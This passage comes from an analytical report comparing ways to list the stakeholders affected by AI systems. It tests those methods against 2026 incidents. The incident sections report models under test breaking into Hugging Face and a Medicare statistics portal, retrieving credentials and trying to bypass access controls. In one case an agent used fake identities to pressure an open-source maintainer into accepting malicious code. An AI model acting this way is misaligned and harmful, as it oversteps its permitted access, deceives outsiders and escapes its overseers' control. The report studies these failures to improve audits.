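4. Another model grades each summary from 1 to 5 according to how well it protects privacy.

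In the original design, Clio then arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can move between broad and narrow categories.

The view is strongest when developers combine these records with the drafting tools. If a cluster showed that people were using a chatbot to score rental applications, the developer could enter that use into AHA!, which would list tenants, their families and landlords as stakeholders without anyone at the company having to think of them. The size of the cluster would also indicate how common the use was, helping auditors exclude far-fetched uses before looking for the worst cases.

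Deleting small clusters protects people from being identified, but it also removes rare uses. In a sample of one million conversations, a minimum cluster size of 50 conversations would exclude any use that accounts for fewer than one conversation in 20,000. A larger sample would reveal more uses, but those still excluded could include some of the most dangerous.

Broad clusters, like broadly defined uses, hide people. Splitting a cluster about losing weight could separate people with anorexia from other dieters, but the smaller group might then fall below the minimum size and be left out.

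A list of the most common uses can leave out most of the serious harm. Suppose the ten most common uses make up 85 per cent of conversations. A developer that assesses only those ten covers most conversations, but the other 15 per cent could include nearly all the serious harm. A developer that publishes its leading uses should also publish the share of conversations that falls outside them, and review a sample of those conversations.

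Published figures may also cover only some of a developer's products. *Clio* reports common uses from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. If a property firm built a screening tool on the underlying model, the tool's requests wouldn't be in that sample.

### People outside the conversation

Even a complete record describes only what a user and a model wrote to each other. The requests below are invented:

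| Request | What the record shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Score these rental applications | An agent wants a ranking, and the applicants' details | Whether the agent rejected anybody, and who would have lived with them |
| Plan a dinner for six | A host wants recipes | The guest whose allergy the host forgot to mention |
| Can I claim housing benefit? | A tenant wants to know the rules | The landlord who goes unpaid if the answer is wrong |
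| Write a script for our new helpline chatbot | A charity wants a script | The staff the chatbot will replace |

Of the affected third parties, only the applicants for a flat appear in the usage record, because the agent pasted in their details. The developer could not tell from the record that the others were missing.

Clio can record several features of each conversation, so Anthropic could add one for anybody besides the user whom the answer might affect. This feature would be easy to add and would work well for people whom the user mentions. The entries for everyone else would be guesses, like those AHA! produces, so the developer would again have plausible stakeholders but no evidence that anybody had harmed them.

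People who never use a system can also lose out because others use it. Farsight suggested that pupils without a maths tutoring app might feel left behind, and participants disagreed about whether this counted as a harm of the app. Either way, the app's usage records won't include those pupils.

Usage records also omit outcomes. The record of a tenant-screening conversation contains a score, but not what the agent did with it or whether the applicant found another home. To rate the outcome, an auditor still has to ask the agent or the applicant.

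Before a model's release, the only usage records come from trials. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anybody can run a copy on their own computers, and the developer receives no records from those copies. Some people will run their own copy for privacy or to save money, but somebody forging references has a particular reason to prefer one that nobody monitors. The unrecorded uses may therefore be more harmful on average than the recorded ones.

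### A rough list, updated every month

Supporters of automated lists can accept all this and reply that a careful list made only once is worse than an automated one. ORCAA already treats the matrix as something to keep updating, and automation makes monthly updates practical.

Suppose a team spends a year on a list that covers 90 per cent of a model's use at release. If 5 per cent of use shifts to something new each month, the list covers less than 70 per cent after five months and about 49 per cent after a year (0.9 × 0.95¹²). An automated list that covers only 70 per cent but stays current would therefore cover more than the team's list after five months. These numbers are invented, but the argument for automated lists is convincing wherever use changes quickly.

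Updating the list more often won't add the dinner guest or the unpaid landlord, because usage records omit them for the same reason every month. Updates would help more if the omissions were random. For example, if the list missed a random 30 per cent of affected groups each month, a group would have less than a 3 per cent chance of being missed three months in a row (0.3³).

Incident reports could fill some of these gaps, because a news story may describe a victim who never used the system. *RiskLens* (2026) distinguishes tools that only generate possible harms from those that also use documented cases, such as Farsight and BLIP, which collects the undesirable consequences of digital technology from online articles. A developer could add each newly reported group to its list and then search its usage records for similar cases. This would work for the tenants and workers whom New York City's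 chatbot put at risk, since journalists could test the chatbot themselves. It would be much less likely to help a tenant rejected by a letting agent's private tool, which journalists couldn't test.

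## Where the views part, tested on recent cases

In June and July 2026, several AI models acted against outsiders while their developers or a government institute were still training or testing them. The outsiders included Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models and datasets), an Australian government agency and the maintainer of an open-source project. A stakeholder matrix based on the models' intended uses would not have listed any of them. The cases are therefore a hard test for all five responses, and they bear on four questions on which the responses' supporters disagree.

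### Does every harm belong to a use?

O'Neil thinks an auditor can rate a model only for a particular use. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) goes further and argues that, with a few exceptions, safety questions are meaningless without a specified context.

Narayanan and Kapoor start with phishing. A phishing email might tell somebody about an urgent deadline and ask them to click on a link, as ordinary office emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. So the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails. Similarly, most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask concerns synthetic biology in general. Disinformation doesn't require false statements. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much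 as false information did. A propagandist could have a perfectly accurate model summarise the news, then add the misleading context themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the text of a request often doesn't reveal its use, u in the matrix. Clio might put a phishing email and a marketing email in the same cluster, although only the phishing email needs a row for fraud victims. But they think developers can often identify misuse afterwards by looking at hundreds of requests from one account together.

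Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026, after an AI system had broken into its computers. Its staff asked commercial models to analyse the records of the attack, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards couldn't distinguish somebody responding to an attack from an attacker. The company used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. The disclosure adds that this isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

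Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse. They think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias, and accept that studying the model alone makes sense when the worry is that people will rely on wrong legal or medical answers. They also make an exception for some content that is harmful whoever asks for it, such as sexual images of children. They originally listed nonconsensual sexual images of adults as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether somebody consented.

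*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies that some precautions belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that choosing between them takes judgement. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) criticises many proposed regulations for failing to address what it takes to create powerful AI safely. If a model can do damage during development, rules that take effect at deployment come too late to prevent it.

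The Hugging Face break-in supports this worry. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it happened during internal tests of its models' hacking ability, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible. In July, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI blamed a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that was "pre-release". The difference matters because a model that stays inside the company will never have deployers who could each draw up a matrix, as a pre-release model eventually will.

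Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the test was a context. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and given them hacking tasks, and a model with no route to the internet could not have reached Hugging Face. This is a good answer, but it requires "use" to include training and testing. ORCAA's definition of a use case allows that, since a test too has a purpose and someone who runs it. Article 27 doesn't help, because it covers only what deployers do.

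Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) give some evidence on how much behaviour depends on the model. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that AISI ran a hacking evaluation 122 times across seven models between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real targets outside the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and the other five models took none. The models faced similar conditions, so the choice of model seems to have made a large difference, though how large depends on how many runs each model had.

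Researchers could settle much of this with a bigger experiment that runs several models in several settings, with and without safeguards and with a simulated internet, and counts the harmful actions. If the same models did worst in every setting, it would be reasonable to treat the danger as partly a property of the model. If the ranking changed from setting to setting, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about accidents as well as misuse.

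### A category of harm or somebody who can object

ORCAA's auditors ask people about their concerns. A harm taxonomy lists concerns in advance, and whether it can replace those conversations depends on what they are for.

One purpose is to learn something the auditors don't know. On 19 June, Australian time, an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to OpenAI's account, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company was training and evaluating the model, which it didn't plan to release, and had given it an ordinary research question about public spending on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had accessed anybody's medical records.

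Researchers and academics are the portal's usual users, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". An auditor who rated the incident under "information security" might therefore have chosen yellow. But the Australian government also objected to OpenAI's delay in reporting it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that nobody notified the government until 10 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the access and the company's response.

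In an ethical matrix, prompt notification would have its own column, and Services Australia could have suggested it in a short interview. A careful taxonomy author could think of it too, and NIST's profile does cover disclosing incidents. That author seems less likely to anticipate Hugging Face's complaint, which came from experience, that commercial models had refused to help it investigate a break-in.

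Conversations also help when people disagree about what counts as harm. The auditors in MIT Sloan Management Review discuss American mortgage lenders, who reject Black and Hispanic applicants more often, partly because these applicants have lower credit scores on average. A lender would say that the score measures whether somebody is likely to repay. But mortgage payments have long counted towards the score, while rent payments began to count only in 2014, and only in some versions. A tenant who has paid her rent on time for ten years could object that the score leaves out the best evidence about her. Classifying this dispute as "harmful bias" is correct, but it doesn't settle whether lenders may use the score.

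The case for categories is that many people never get the chance to object. Services Australia had a prime minister to complain on its behalf, but the open-source maintainer didn't know about AISI's test beforehand. If developers acted only on objections, governments and large companies would get most of their attention. A category such as hacking at least gives a developer a reason to protect people who haven't complained.

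Consultation is also meant to give people a say in decisions that affect them. ORCAA's auditors leave those decisions to the organisation's leaders, so the people they interview can express their views but can't veto a decision. Suresh and colleagues want affected communities to have more power than that. They argue that a "participatory ceiling" limits people's influence over general-purpose models.

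An experiment could test how much information consultation adds. Two teams could assess the same product, one with a taxonomy and the other with interviews, and independent judges could count the serious concerns that only the interviews found. If there were hardly any, the taxonomy would be the better choice for finding concerns. The experiment couldn't show whether people are entitled to a say, because that is a moral question.

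### Missing a party or describing everyone thinly

A matrix for one use describes a few parties in detail but leaves out everyone affected by other uses. Auditors can include nearly everyone by listing generic roles instead, but such a table gives little detail about them. Because auditors have limited time, they have to accept some loss of both coverage and detail.

Suppose that 30 groups each have one serious concern, and that an auditor can afford 30 interviews. Each interview has an even chance of revealing the group's concern, so three interviews with the same group have an 87.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.5³). The auditor can interview the ten worst-affected groups three times each, or all 30 groups once:

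| Concerns the auditor expects to find | Ten groups, three interviews each | Thirty groups, one interview each |
|---|---|---|
| Among the ten worst-affected groups | 8.75 | 5 |
| Among the other twenty groups | 0 | 10 |

Interviewing everybody finds more concerns than concentrating on the worst-affected groups, 15 against 8.75, but only 5 of the 15 come from those groups. If each of their concerns matters w times as much as one of the others, concentrating on them is better whenever 8.75w is greater than 5w + 10, which is when w is above about 2.7. A weight that high is easily plausible for harms such as a relapse into anorexia or the loss of a home.

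However, the auditor has to know which ten groups are worst affected. If she picks ten at random, she still expects to find 8.75 concerns, but they are no more serious on average than the 15 she would find by interviewing everybody. Interviewing everybody is then better, however large w is. So the disagreement is largely about triage, and people should prefer coverage to detail unless they trust a rough ranking of the dangers.

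How much a vague description of stakeholders matters also depends on the remedy. The row "anybody whose computers the model could reach" is vague, but cutting the test off from the internet protects everybody in it, and the developer doesn't need to tell them apart to do that. With the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa, the safe answer depended on who was reading, so a row for "users" would have been little help.

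Vague descriptions of stakeholders cause more problems after an incident, because somebody has to contact the people affected. OpenAI sent its warning to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, shows that the agency's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The news would have arrived sooner if OpenAI had kept a named contact for each government whose websites its models were likely to visit. But a contact list would not have shortened the roughly four weeks between OpenAI learning of the incident and sending the email.

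An auditing firm that has kept its old matrices could get better evidence than these invented numbers. For each harm that later occurred, it could check whether the victims had no row or a row too vague to suggest a precaution. If missing rows were more common, auditors should list more groups, even if that means fewer interviews with each.

### Who should write the list?

The choice is usually between the developer, which knows the model, and the deployer, which knows the people. The three incidents of 2026 complicate this choice because none involved a deployer in the ordinary sense.

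The Australian incident favours the developer. Information Age's timeline shows that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Services Australia did not know about it until it read the email in September. OpenAI's review also found activity at three other Australian bodies. When the government announced the breach on 24 September, Marles described the contact with these three as "entirely normal". OpenAI's statement four days later was less reassuring. IT-Online reports that it was unclear whether OpenAI's agents should have had access to some of the Victorian health department's data, and that agents had tried and failed to bypass access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

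But a developer's knowledge helps others only if the developer reports it fully and accurately. In its first email, OpenAI told Services Australia that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. In the later statement, OpenAI said that the model had retrieved credentials. OpenAI may have learned more in between, but an auditor at the agency who relied on the email would have rated the risk too low.

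Narayanan and Kapoor have a more general reason to distrust developers' lists. If a developer discovers that criminals can use its model for hacking and has no way to prevent this, it has to admit that it is releasing the model knowingly, so it is better off not finding out. They therefore want outsiders to lead the search for misuse, although they warn that funding can bias outsiders too. The events of 2026 fit this argument only partly. OpenAI began its review after the Hugging Face break-in, which Hugging Face had already made public, but it then reported incidents that the Australian agencies hadn't noticed.

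In the Hugging Face intrusion, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could have listed every affected party alone. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and it advised its users to replace their access tokens. It was still checking whether partners or customers were affected, and it didn't yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI made that connection on 20 July. Its records also showed that the agents had entered an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, which Hugging Face had no way of knowing.

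AISI's case adds a third candidate, the tester. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. Business Standard reports that in the most serious case, an agent used several fake identities to press the maintainer of a widely available open-source project to accept malicious code, which a human reviewer rejected. The agent also tried to get other real people to run harmful files. Anthropic and OpenAI had built the models, but AISI had chosen the conditions, so it was in the best position to ask beforehand who might be harmed if an agent acted outside the test.

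According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts were unsuccessful and, as far as AISI knows, caused no real-world harm. The maintainer still belongs on the list of stakeholders, because being the target of an attempt to trick you into endangering your software's users is a reason to complain even if the attempt fails. It is less obvious who should receive the complaint when the attempt was made by a program in a government test.

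A sensible rule would be that whoever runs the model for a given activity writes the list, and that the developer must tell them what it knows about the model. OpenAI would list the parties for its own tests, AISI would do so for its tests, and New York City for its chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a related legal idea, the least cost avoider principle, which assigns responsibility to whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. The rule works less well for a letting agent who builds a screening tool, because he knows who the tenants are but has little reason to list them.

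Researchers could test who writes the best stakeholder lists by asking a developer, a deployer and an independent group to each draw up a list for the same product, then comparing the lists with the complaints that arrive over the next year. They should also compare what each list cost, since a developer can spread its costs over thousands of customers and a letting agent can't.

### Five responses and three incidents

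The table below is this report's own comparison, made in hindsight. It shows the most specific row or category that each response could plausibly have produced for the affected party before the event:

| | Hugging Face (July) | Medicare statistics portal (June) | Open-source maintainer (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix per use | "Outside organisations", if OpenAI had made a matrix for the test | "Publishers of public statistics" | "People outside the test", if AISI had made a matrix for it |
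| Layers or domains | Perhaps "software platforms", in a group for the software industry | Probably nothing | "Open-source maintainers", in a group for the software industry |
| Harm taxonomy | Hacking, with no party | Hacking, with no party | Hacking, with no party |
| Roles or the public | "Society", or people exposed to others' decisions | The same | The same |
| Generated lists and usage records | "Owners of outside systems" | "Public websites" | "Other internet users" |

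No response would have named Hugging Face, Services Australia or the maintainer in advance. The row for maintainers comes closest to an exception, because a shared group for the software industry could well have included them, since almost everyone in that industry depends on open-source code.

The Medicare portal is the strongest argument for making a separate matrix for each use. OpenAI had asked the model to find public statistics, so an auditor who examined this task could easily have thought to include a row for their publishers. But if she had interviewed a publisher, she would probably have heard about overloaded servers and misquoted figures. Few people would expect a program looking up spending on skin medicines to break into the website, so the matrix could have included publishers and still lacked a column for break-ins.

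The incidents are a problem for layered evaluation, where affected people are first considered at the human interaction layer. OpenAI and AISI were still measuring capability when their agents reached outsiders. The capability layer needs its own list of people the testing could affect, at least when the model can take actions and not just write text.

The taxonomies did best at anticipating the kind of harm. NIST's profile included hacking in 2024, and the EU's code of practice listed both offensive hacking and loss of control in 2025. Neither indicates whose computers an agent might enter. The roles in Douglas and colleagues describe the affected parties accurately but are no more specific. All three parties were exposed to a risk that other people had decided to take, which is also true of the dinner guest with an allergy.

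Usage records were much more useful after the event. A chat about a dinner party may never mention the guest, but an agent that enters a computer system usually leaves a record of which system it was. OpenAI could therefore identify Services Australia exactly, though it took nearly eight weeks. AISI was faster, and detected unusual data transfers on the last day of its test runs. As developers give models more ability to act, records of those actions may identify affected third parties better than records of conversations have.

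A row might not have prevented any of this. OpenAI already had controls to keep the models it was testing off the internet, so somebody there had evidently considered the danger to outsiders, but the controls failed. A row could have made more difference at AISI, because it had chosen to give the agents internet access. An auditor who asked what could happen to people outside the test might have persuaded AISI to restrict that access.

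Three incidents are also a poor sample. They all happened during training or tests within about six weeks, and all involved unauthorised action on computers, so they favour any taxonomy that includes hacking. Three cases of bad medical advice would have made the per-use matrix look much stronger.

### New York City's chatbot

New York City's business chatbot is an ordinary deployment, with a known operator and purpose. The auditors writing in MIT Sloan Management Review cite a March 2024 report by the news site The Markup that the chatbot gave wrong answers about rental assistance and tips.

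If the city had defined "questions about renting out a flat" and "questions about paying staff" as separate uses, its matrix might have looked like this. The colours are a guess, since nobody has interviewed the parties:

| | The chatbot wrongly permits something illegal | The chatbot declines to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Landlords and employers who ask | Yellow: they may break the law unknowingly | Yellow: they have to ask elsewhere |
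| Tenants on rental assistance | Red: they may lose a home | Green |
| Workers who receive tips | Red: they may lose wages | Green |
| The city | Yellow: it undermines its own laws | Yellow: the chatbot is less useful |

A tenants' organisation could have supplied the most important test in its first interview. If the city had asked how the chatbot might fail tenants, the organisation would very likely have mentioned landlords who turn away people on rental assistance. The city could then have spent an afternoon asking the chatbot, in ten different wordings, whether landlords may do this. If the chatbot answered wrongly one time in five and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer in ten would be about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

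Apart from drafting tools such as Farsight, the other responses would have done less well before launch. Such a tool could probably have suggested both tenants and waiters once somebody had described the chatbot's purpose. A taxonomy would have classified the fault as confabulation, which NIST defines by its effect on users, so it might have missed tenants who never used the chatbot. A table of roles would have put tenants under "society". A shared group for housing would have listed tenants but perhaps not waiters, who belong to a different field. Usage records would have helped soon after launch, because a landlord who asks whether he can refuse a tenant on rental assistance mentions the affected third party.
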